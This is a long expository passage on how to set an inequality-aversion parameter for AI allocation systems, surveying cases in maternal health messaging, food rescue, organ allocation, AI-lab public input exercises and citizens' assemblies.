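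The largest difficulty is that governments have estimated ε for income, which they can measure in the same unit for everybody, whereas SAHELI counts weeks of listening. ARMMAN records the mothers' incomes and could apply the British weights to them, but that would not be the same as setting ε for listening. Suppose one mother has half the median income and listened for twenty weeks, while another has the median income and listened for two. Income weights with ε at 1.3 make an extra week for the first mother count 2.5 times as much as one for the second, whereas the Nash rule, applied to weeks of listening, makes an extra week for the second mother count ten times as much as one for the first.

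Income weights may not be appropriate here. They correct for poor people being willing to pay less for the same benefit, but SAHELI doesn't measure benefits by what people would pay. It counts a week as 1 for every mother, just as US agencies value every prevented death at $12 million. By OMB's reasoning, ARMMAN should therefore not add a weight for income. The official value would not determine how much more a week should count for a mother who has nearly stopped listening.

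Hemel's point about incentives applies to some AI systems more than others. A mother is unlikely to stop listening just to get a phone call. But if a city allocated housing repairs by building condition with a high ε, landlords might let their buildings decay to move up the list. Income tax data would not show that loss, and the regulator would need a separate estimate for each programme.

For these reasons, a single national ε for all AI systems would make little sense. An authority could more usefully require each deployer to publish its ε, the unit it applies to, that unit's zero point, and the results at ε = 0. It could then set a permitted range for one kind of programme at a time. Officials would still have to choose the range for listening to health messages, and neither the American nor the British value gives them a starting point.

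## Values chosen by the people an allocation system affects

The people an allocation affects could choose ε themselves. A mother in ARMMAN's programme knows things that a regulator would have to guess, such as whether her twentieth week of messages taught her anything. Her consent also matters, because a high ε moves calls from some mothers to others. The mothers' agreement to that seems to count for more than the approval of an engineer who loses nothing either way.

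Neither argument is complete. A mother knows how much losing a call harms her, but not how much it harms a stranger. And when a group agrees to a rule, the members who are worse off under it may not have agreed.

There is also a practical reason to involve the people affected, since they can refuse to cooperate. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that Boston commissioned to set school start times. Its designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the community. The community objected, and the city never used the software.

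### A food charity's matching rule

Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers decided where each load went, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 loads. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving that was worth.

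The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The questions described the recipients by eight factors, including travel time, local poverty, number of clients and donations received in the past three months. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor.

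Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand, and most of those who did so answered another 50 to 100 questions afterwards. Of the fifteen people who finished the process, ten decided that the model estimated from their answers represented them better, and five chose their own rule. The two methods could produce different priorities. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought about daily operations and put more weight on travel time. She chose the model estimated from those comparisons.

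When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings by giving each recipient more points the higher a model places it. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Participants also said how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent of the weight, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Each group's share was split evenly among its members, so one staff member's vote counted about five times as much as the vote of one person from a recipient organisation. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight, because the staff knew the whole operation.

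Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

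The algorithm spread the food more evenly and shortened the typical drive, but it is unclear how much of this came from participation. The dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, so almost any written rule that accounted for past donations would have spread the food further. A fairer test would have compared the participants' algorithm with one the staff designed alone.

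Participation changed what some people believed. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many did not. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Kidneys and years of life

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for who gets donated organs in the United States. In the 2000s its kidney committee developed a score based on life years from transplant, or LYFT. LYFT was how much longer a patient could expect to live with a new kidney than on dialysis, with a year on dialysis counting for less than a year with a working transplant. The committee planned to combine LYFT with the time each patient had already spent on dialysis.

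The committee asked for comments on the proposed kidney allocation score in 2008 and held a public forum in 2009. Critics objected that the score would move kidneys from older patients to younger ones, that its predictions were too unreliable for individuals, and that few patients could follow the calculation. The committee dropped the score. The rules that took effect in 2014 gave expected survival a smaller role. The 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest.

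People in the field still remember that the community rejected LYFT. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) includes a comment from someone who thought a new proposal closely resembled it.

Maximising the years gained is the utilitarian rule applied to years of life. Whether its rejection supports a higher ε depends on which years count. Suppose a kidney could go to a 30-year-old who would live 10 more years without it and 22 with it, or to a 60-year-old who would live 4 without it and 11 with it. The younger patient would gain 12 years and the older one 7. If the outcome is the number of years each person has left, the kidney should go to the older patient once ε passes about 0.69. If the outcome is the length of a whole life, the younger patient is worse off and should get the kidney at any ε of zero or more.

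Someone who objected on behalf of older patients may have favored a high ε for remaining years, or may have thought that expected years should not decide who gets a kidney at all. Comments on a single proposal can't show which view a person held. They also come from people who chose to write, so counting them is a poor way to measure what most patients want.

### A survey and the lung score

The OPTN later began moving to composite scores, a system it calls continuous distribution. Each candidate gets points for several attributes, and the organ is offered first to the candidate with the most points. Lung allocation was the first to change, in 2023.

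To help set the weights, the OPTN asked patients, families and professionals to compare attributes two at a time and judge how much more important one was than the other. For example, if someone considers medical urgency as important as survival after the transplant, and twice as important as a short journey for the organ, that person's answers give weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The lung committee used the answers together with computer simulations, so the survey alone did not determine the weights.

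In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, composite scores cut deaths on the waiting list by 36 to 47 per cent, with larger reductions when travel was given less weight. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early results from actual use and finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

The weights have since changed against the lung committee's advice. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, found in preliminary analyses that more lungs were going to patients out of sequence, ahead of people higher on the list (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). The rise correlated with the introduction of the new score.

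The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, notes that the committee voted unanimously in November not to change the points. The OPTN's board voted for a change anyway on 20 November, using an emergency procedure that requires public comment only afterwards, within six months. In February 2026, the foundation and other patient groups wrote to ask for an explanation.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains that placement efficiency, which rewards short and simple journeys, rose from 10 to 15 per cent and every other weight fell in proportion. That gives these figures:

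| Attribute | Earlier weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being hard to match biologically | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ before | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The five-point change increased the weight of placement efficiency by 59 per cent relative to that of the risk of dying on the waiting list.

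HRSA (2026) announced that the public could comment until 3 July, eight weeks after the new weights took effect. Commenters asked the board to reverse its vote, and one complained that the change put geography ahead of medical urgency.

HRSA's reason was serious. If transplant teams skip down the list because distant lungs are hard to place, the published weights don't determine who gets them, whatever the community wanted. But a correlation in a preliminary analysis is weak grounds for overruling the committee, and the board could have asked patients before it voted. As this case shows, a survey gives patients little protection when the body that ran it can change the result.

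HRSA has also halted work on composite scores for other organs. Its *Modernization in Action* announced a pause on all new policy work of this kind, and its *A Year in Review* (2026) makes ending the pause conditional on fixing out-of-sequence allocation. The pause affected a promising way to involve people in setting the kidney rules. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) describes a simulator that models a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, while the old one took more than six hours. Members of the kidney committee could explore thousands of policies on a website and see each one's results, much as a deployer would with a portfolio. Patients could use the same tool.

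### Working out ε from people's choices

Participants in these exercises were never asked for ε. They set weights on attributes. A weight on poverty or urgency does not show how quickly a gain should lose importance as the recipient becomes better off, although the right set of choices can show this.

The food charity's questions come close, because they included both past donations and travel time. Suppose that one more donation to an organisation that already gets d donations a year is worth d^(−ε) times some constant, and that every minute of driving costs the same. The extra driving that someone should accept to serve an organisation with a donations, instead of an otherwise identical one with b, is then

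$$T(a,b)=k\,(a^{-\varepsilon}-b^{-\varepsilon})$$

where k depends on how the person values a minute. Asking about two pairs removes k:

$$\frac{T(10,20)}{T(20,40)}=2^{\varepsilon}$$

Someone who would drive 12 extra minutes to serve an organisation with 10 donations instead of 20, and 6 extra minutes to serve one with 20 instead of 40, has an ε of 1. If they would drive only 3 extra minutes in the second case, their ε would be 2. A person who would not drive any further in either case has an ε of zero.

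An analyst cannot get these answers from the models that Lee and colleagues estimated from pairs, because those models subtract the same amount for every past donation. In them, the gap between 20 and 40 donations always justifies twice as much driving as the gap between 10 and 20, whereas any positive ε implies that it justifies less than twice as much. The analyst would have to return to the original choices and fit the curve above, probably with more questions per person.

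The resulting ε would also apply to donations to organisations. One of the charity's recipient organisations served 500 people a month and another served 20, so the same number of donations meant very different amounts of food per person. To get an ε for the people eating the food, an analyst would have to adjust for the number of people each organisation serves before asking the question.

### Asking about the objective directly

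A designer could also ask people how much they mind inequality. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), show how the answers could enter the calculation. In an ordinary allocation system, people report how much they value each item and the designer decides what to maximise. Here, each person also reports two numbers: a, for how much they dislike being behind others, and b, for how much they dislike being ahead. Person i's score for an allocation is

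$$v_i=u_i-a_iD_i-b_iL_i$$

where uᵢ is the value of what they receive. Dᵢ adds up how far each better-off person is ahead of them and divides by the number of other people, and Lᵢ does the same for their own lead over those who are worse off. The system maximises the sum of everyone's scores.

Suppose person 1 is far ahead of person 2, b₁ is 0.1 and a₂ is 0.2. An item is worth 10 to person 1 and 6 to person 2. Giving it to person 2 rather than person 1 lowers the total value by 4 but leaves the gap 16 smaller. The smaller gap is worth (0.1 + 0.2) × 16 = 4.8, more than the 4 lost, so person 2 gets the item.

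If everyone reports the same a and b, this is a form of generalised Gini welfare. The weights fall in equal steps from 1 + a + b for the worst-off person to 1 − a − b for the best-off. Of the earlier policies, A with outcomes (9, 9, 2) and B with outcomes (6, 6, 5), the choice switches from A to B when a + b exceeds 0.5. As with other Gini weights, people's answers do not convert into a single ε.

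Shirali and colleagues prove that the total value lost by using people's answers grows at most roughly in proportion to their aversion to inequality, however many people take part. The loss under some standard fairness requirements has no such limit. For example, guaranteeing that nobody prefers another person's share can lose almost all of the total value as the number of people grows.

The limit is still loose. If everyone in a large population reports 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b, it allows a loss of up to 46 per cent, but a loss that large requires worse-off people to want the same items as better-off people and value them only about half as much. When people's valuations are independent and reasonably spread out, the expected loss rises with the square of their aversion, so mild aversion causes little loss.

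Measured by the scores v, aversion to inequality can benefit the people who are behind by many times what it takes from the total. If two people value an item almost equally, moving it to the one who is behind barely lowers the total and can close a wide gap. But one person can lose heavily. When n people want the same things and one wants them slightly more, maximising the total gives that person nearly everything, and even mild aversion to inequality can cut their share to about 1/n. Few people would call that unfair, but part of the reason for asking those affected to choose the parameter was to get their consent, which this person may not give.

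These results are theorems, and no one has tested the method with real participants. It assumes that people can put numbers on their feelings about inequality and will report them honestly. It also favours people who say they mind inequality more. If person 2 had reported a₂ = 0, perhaps because she had stopped expecting equal treatment, the narrower gap would be worth only 1.6 and the item would go to person 1. Similarly, a mother who expects little from a health programme could get fewer calls. A designer could avoid this by averaging everyone's answers and applying the same a and b to each person, but each person would then have less influence over the rule.

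### Who counts as affected

In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that they generally knew nothing about how the food arrived, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. That is understandable in a first trial, but it left out the people whose meals depend on the rule. The participants gave 46 per cent of the vote to the charity's own staff, who under a stricter definition would count as deployers and have no vote.

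In every allocation system, someone has to decide who counts as affected before anyone can vote, and the people left out cannot object through the vote itself. A kidney rule affects people on the waiting list, people whose doctors never put them on it, and people whose kidneys will fail in ten years. ARMMAN's rule affects the mothers enrolled now, their babies and the women who will enrol next year.

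The people counted as affected rarely have an equal voice. The charity recruited by email, and all but one of the participants were white. Of the 16 who gave details about themselves, 14 had a university degree. Volunteering for the charity also requires a car and free time, so even a representative sample of volunteers would leave out many poor people.

Taking part is also a lot of work. The process took a year, with four or five sessions per person, and eight people left early because their schedules or jobs changed. They included four of the six donors and three of the eight people from recipient organisations, but none of the staff. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, and patients who answered a survey about lungs and then saw the board overrule their committee have some reason to feel that way. People may also stay away on purpose,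 which *Power to the People?* (2022) treats as a form of participation, but an organiser who counts only completed surveys would miss it.

Designers keep much of the control even when everybody takes part. The researchers in Pittsburgh picked the eight factors from earlier interviews and left out the type of organisation because they feared it would invite prejudice. They also proposed the Borda rule, and several participants said they could not think of an alternative. These decisions were sensible, but each limited what participants could choose. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that the field has no shared principles for such decisions, so a company can ask its users one narrow question and call the result participatory.

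The designer's most important decision for ε is what to count as the outcome. If the outcome is weeks of listening, mothers who can choose any ε still can't say that the programme should count healthy babies instead. An organiser could let them choose the outcome first, and could promise in advance to use the ε they choose or publish its reasons for refusing.

The cheapest way for ARMMAN to ask 200,000 mothers is by phone, but the women most likely to answer are those who already listen to the messages. A higher ε would mostly help the women who have stopped listening, so a phone survey would tend to miss those with the most to gain. ARMMAN would have to visit some of them at home, choosing them at random, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members.

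## Values chosen by representative public assemblies

A deliberative assembly is a group that organisers select by lottery to resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue and make a recommendation. ARMMAN could ask an assembly drawn from its 200,000 enrolled mothers to choose ε, or a state government could ask one drawn from all the adults in the state.

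Choosing an assembly by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat. If ARMMAN drew 40 mothers, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance, including those who had stopped listening, though mothers who declined the invitation would still be missing. Members also get days to think about a question that a survey respondent answers in seconds. Members drawn from the general public would have little to gain from any particular ε, because most of them will never be on the call list, but they would have to learn from the mothers what a missed call means.

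If 60 per cent of the population want a higher ε, an assembly of 40 people chosen at random has about a one-in-eight chance of starting out tied or leaning the other way. Discussion could correct that or make it worse, so a close vote in a single assembly is weak evidence of what the public would choose.

### Groups choosing a rule for incomes

The best evidence on what small groups decide comes from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992). They tested two predictions about which rule for distributing income people would choose before knowing their own income. The philosopher John Rawls, who called this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance, thought people would choose maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility.

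The participants were students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland, working in groups of five. They studied four rules: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group discussed the rules, usually for about 25 minutes, and in most experiments had to choose one unanimously. In the basic design, the experimenters then gave each student a random income from a distribution that fitted the group's rule, and paid the student money in proportion to that income. If a group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

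Of the 98 experiments, 81 ended with a rule that the group had chosen.

| Rule | Groups | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average above a floor | 63 | None |
| Highest average | 10 | 0 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | None |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1 | ∞ |

The floor won at all four universities, even though Poland was communist at the time and Ronald Reagan was the American president. Seven groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the researchers replicating the experiment called a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. In the discussions, students said nobody should starve but worried that a generous floor would weaken the incentive to work. Many opposed a limit on the gap because they hoped to earn a lot themselves.

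Groups that agreed on a floor still had to choose its level. The average was about $11,000 a year at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000, almost twice as much, in Warsaw. The hypothetical poverty line was $10,000.

The list of options included ε = 0 and ε = ∞ but no value in between, so a group that would have preferred the Nash rule had to choose another rule, and the floor was probably the nearest substitute. The experiments are strong evidence against both extremes, but they don't show that people prefer a floor to a moderate ε.

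Self-interest may also explain part of the result. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that, behind the veil, "2% of society lives in poverty" means a 2 per cent chance of living in poverty oneself. A student who cared about nobody else might still want a floor as insurance. An assembly whose members will never be on ARMMAN's call list would not have this motive and might choose differently.

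### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people online in the United Kingdom for five studies. Each participant harvested virtual trees in one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for each tree. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would add to the harvest of the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not.

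The odds ratios below compare participants who did not know their field with those who did. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent of the uninformed ones would.

| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
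| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and their effects are much smaller than the first one.

Participants then got a new field and chose again. In the larger repeat, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. Among people who had chosen to maximise the total and now had a selfish reason to switch, 29 per cent of the uninformed and 33 per cent of the informed kept their choice. A deployed system's rule would need constant revision if people dropped it once they saw how it affected them.

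Weidinger and colleagues think fairness drove the choices more than caution did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil of ignorance, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But people gave those explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally talk about fairness, whatever their motive was.

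Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the result with neutral labels arose because people need a description in words before they reason morally about a rule. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may partly explain participants' choices in the other studies. A study of 235 people is too small to show which explanation is right.

The participants did not discuss the choice with anyone, and they had only two options, both extreme. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, published in Nautilus, Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said "democratically legitimate avenues are required" to settle the principles. They did not test a floor, though their paper recommends testing one.

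### Why a floor is not a value of ε

An assembly that behaved like most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups would reject the parameter that the developer had asked it to set. The floor rule is

$$\text{maximise }\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\ge f\ \text{ for every } i$$

where f is the floor. Below f, a person has absolute priority. Above it, a gain counts the same whoever gets it. A power mean has no such threshold, because the weight on a person's gain falls smoothly as that person's outcome rises.

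Two choices show that no ε can reproduce the rule. With a floor of 3, policy A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), fails, so the rule selects policy B, with outcomes (6, 6, 5). A power mean ranks B above A only if ε is above about 0.85. If the options are instead (12, 12, 4) and (9, 9, 9), both clear the floor, so the rule selects (12, 12, 4), which has the higher average. A power mean ranks that option first only if ε is below about 0.36. Someone who makes both choices is applying one rule consistently, but no value of ε fits both.

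A developer could still build the rule into a system as a training constraint, and could combine it with a positive ε above the floor. A floor of "at least three weeks of messages" is also much easier to discuss than an exponent. But the rule doesn't cover cases where no policy can meet the floor, which are likely in a programme with 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 mothers, so the assembly would have to choose a fallback. If it told the system to leave as few mothers as possible below the floor, the calls would tend to go to mothers just under it, because they are the easiest to lift above it, and the mothers who listened least would get nothing.

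It would also have to specify whether the floor protects individuals or groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that rules philosophers state for individuals can go wrong when a designer applies them to group averages. A group that averages five weeks clears a three-week floor even if half its mothers listen for nine weeks and the other half for one.

### Public input at the AI laboratories

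In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform. Anthropic then trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics.

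The organisers made many decisions along the way. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and cut the total to 275 by removing duplicates and anything irrelevant or offensive. They kept the statements with the most support across two opinion groups, up to the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. To measure that support, they multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

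$$\text{score}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 1})\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 2})$$

Ranking statements by this product applies the Nash rule to the two groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 76 per cent support in both groups ranks just above one with 95 and 60 per cent, although the second has the higher average. The organisers had therefore chosen ε = 1 for combining opinions before the public gave any.

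The method could not have produced an ε for the chatbot itself. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and one of the starting statements was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Agreeing with it doesn't show how much a participant would take from everyone else to help those communities. Participants cast about 38 votes each and did not deliberate together as an assembly would.

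Two years later, OpenAI ran a different kind of exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model that ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with them about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals, and that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". It also says it is less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, which are the ones an outsider would most want to influence.

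Laboratories have continued to ask the public for opinions. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 48 per cent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. But no large laboratory appears to have promised to follow a public body's decisions. One Project's *How to Make AI*, which argues for citizens' assemblies with real authority, notes that the experiments in democratic input that OpenAI funded in 2023 never became binding.

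Government purchasing could put pressure on developers. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a council with public involvement write constitutions, and that some federal contracts go only to models trained on them. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* would instead give preference to models whose decisions and reasoning in test scenarios best match those of a representative sample of the public. Either scheme could include an ε or a floor for allocation systems, but would put little pressure on a non-profit such as ARMMAN that sells nothing to the government.

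### Civic assemblies on AI in 2026

Unlike the laboratories, Snohomish County, in Washington State, brought people together to deliberate. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how the county government should use AI. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The work took over 1,000 hours in total, about 25 per member.

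The assembly shows that ordinary residents can produce detailed advice on AI within a few weeks, but it is weaker evidence that they could set ε. Members can approve 35 recommendations without deciding how much of one to give up for another, whereas every increase in ε leaves somebody with less.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to help pace the development of the most powerful systems. They argue that laboratories and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that evaluators engaged by the laboratories and applying the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't provide that trust. The same reasoning applies to ε. An auditor can confirm that a clinic's system uses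 the value the clinic chose, but this does little to reassure a patient who thinks the clinic chose it to improve its averages.

A global assembly would take years. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* therefore suggests starting with an online consultation through AI platforms, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. That would be fast, but it would reach only people who use the platforms, and the companies whose conduct is in question would run the channel.

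*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes a more limited role for assemblies, which suits ε better. In its proposal for emergencies, they would set the bounds of official action in advance and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly on health programmes could likewise set a default ε and a permitted range, let ARMMAN choose within it, and meet again a year later to look at who got calls. One assembly could cover many programmes, which would also spread the cost.

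Such an assembly still needs somebody to act on its conclusions. The Social Science Research Council carries a call for "docking points", places in the new institutions of AI governance where officials have to hear and engage with public deliberations. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies and global deliberation, has sent the United Nations recommendations on how to support them. A duty to listen is a modest demand, and the patients whose lung committee lost to its own board had at least that much. A deployer could offer more by promising, before the assembly meets, to use any value within technical limits that it publishes in advance. (Whether an assembly has the authority to bind anyone is a separate question.)

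### Using AI agents to reduce the cost

An assembly takes 25 hours of each member's time, so few organisations could hold one for every system. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding method, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. They asked 746 people to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: through such an agent, by personally joining a discussion with AI agents, or by giving their views to a single model that decided alone.

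Most people preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their views more when they joined the discussion, which is a major reason for holding an assembly.

Some agents had more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, a simulated person got a budget closer to their own preferences if they told their agent to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later did better, and so did agents built on Claude. A lottery gives every member an equal seat, but these differences would give more influence to members who write better instructions.

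Replacing people with simulated members would be worse. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with 33 groups of AI agents. The floor rule won in 29 of them, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Part of that gap probably comes from the seven Polish groups that had to stop early, since exactly seven human groups failed to agree. Among groups that reached agreement, the floor rule won in 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human ones. The more serious problem is that the agents' choices shifted when the researchers switched between American and Chinese models, so an organiser could change the public's supposed opinion by changing supplier. How the agents reached agreement also varied with the language of their instructions.

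### A question that an assembly could answer

Few members would have a view about exponents, and even simple rules confuse some people. Weidinger and colleagues excluded about one participant in six, mostly for failing a short comprehension test. An organiser can avoid the exponent by asking members to choose between two tables of outcomes. In *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2018) asked online participants to choose between two income distributions for seven or nine people.

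For ARMMAN, each table could show how many weeks of messages mothers in three equally large groups would hear. Four questions would reveal a good deal:

| Question | More unequal option | More equal option | ε above which a power mean picks the more equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 9, 2) | (6, 6, 5) | 0.85 |
| 2 | (9, 9, 3) | (6, 6, 5) | 1.7 |
| 3 | (9, 9, 4) | (6, 6, 5) | 3.7 |
| 4 | (12, 12, 4) | (9, 9, 9) | 0.36 |

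A member who picks the more equal option in question 1 and the more unequal one in questions 2 and 3 could have an ε of 1 or want a floor of three weeks. Question 4 distinguishes the two, because a member with an ε of 1 would pick (9, 9, 9) and one who wants the floor would pick (12, 12, 4). The organiser therefore learns whether ε is the right parameter before asking anyone to set it.

The questions put to an assembly should force a trade-off, because ARMMAN can't use an endorsement of "fair access for all mothers" to set the parameter. When Anthis and colleagues let simulated participants draft policies in ordinary prose, the participants were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Real disagreement appeared only when they had to divide a fixed budget.

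Wording can still sway the answers. In Telle and Tjøtta (2023), *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, people decided how much money to move from one stranger to another. The experimenters kept the choices the same and changed only the context of the option to move nothing, which strongly affected what people chose. The organiser should therefore give different members different wordings and orders, and publish the results for each. Outsiders should also check the briefing materials, as academics and civil society groups did for a forum on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held with national samples in the United States and India.

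The tables should not at first reveal which mothers are in which group. Members could vote, discuss their reasons and vote again before learning that the third group consists, for example, of mothers who share a phone. If many members then changed their answers, they would be objecting to who loses rather than to how unequal the result is, and no value of ε or the floor could resolve that objection.

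## Whether the value can be measured or must be chosen on ethical grounds

The four questions suggested for an assembly would produce an elicited value, an estimate of ε inferred from people's choices. Some economists would use such an estimate directly. Others hold that people's choices can't determine which trade-offs between people are fair, so somebody has to adopt an ethically chosen value, one based on moral argument regardless of what the public's choices show.

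Climate economists have argued over whether ε between generations should be measured or chosen on ethical grounds. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek recount in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* that Nicholas Stern used a value of 1 in his 2007 review. William Nordhaus replied that a model should reproduce the interest and savings rates seen in markets, which led him to 2 and later to 1.45. Partha Dasgupta thought 1.5 to 3 more reasonable.

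### What each method measures

One way to estimate ε is from choices under risk. Suppose someone with a life satisfaction of 6 out of 10 could take a treatment that would either raise it to 8 or lower it to 4. If they accept only when the chance of the bad result is p or less, then

$$\frac{u(6)-u(4)}{u(8)-u(6)}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where u is the value they put on each level. If p is one third, the two points they might lose count twice as much as the two they might gain, which fits ε = 2. This measures caution about one's own life. To get an ε for society, a researcher has to assume that a gap between two people matters in the same way as a gap between two possible futures of one person.

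Another method uses small transfers. The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak before the trip stopped being worthwhile. For a small transfer, the smallest share that must arrive is

$$\left(\frac{x_{\text{poor}}}{x_{\text{rich}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

If a rich person has five times a poor person's income, a transfer between them is worthwhile only if at least 45 cents of each dollar reaches the poor person at ε = 0.5, 20 cents at ε = 1 and 4 cents at ε = 2.

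Researchers also ask people to choose between whole societies, one with a higher average income and the other with a more equal distribution. Choosing the more equal society loses some money, as the leaky bucket does, but no particular person pays for it. If respondents imagine living in the society themselves, their answers mix concern about inequality with a wish to insure against being poor. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) tried to separate the two using choices between imagined societies and lotteries. Median risk aversion was between 2 and 3, and most people were also willing to pay extra to live in a more equal society.

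The last method works backwards from existing taxes. Higher taxes on the rich discourage some work, so an analyst can look for the ε at which the present tax system best balances redistribution against lost work. Suppose the rich have four times the income of the poor, and the last dollar taxed from the rich delivers 50 cents to the poor once people have cut their hours. A government that stops raising taxes at that point has an ε of 0.5. If the analyst thinks that only 25 cents reaches the poor, the same tax law implies an ε of 1.

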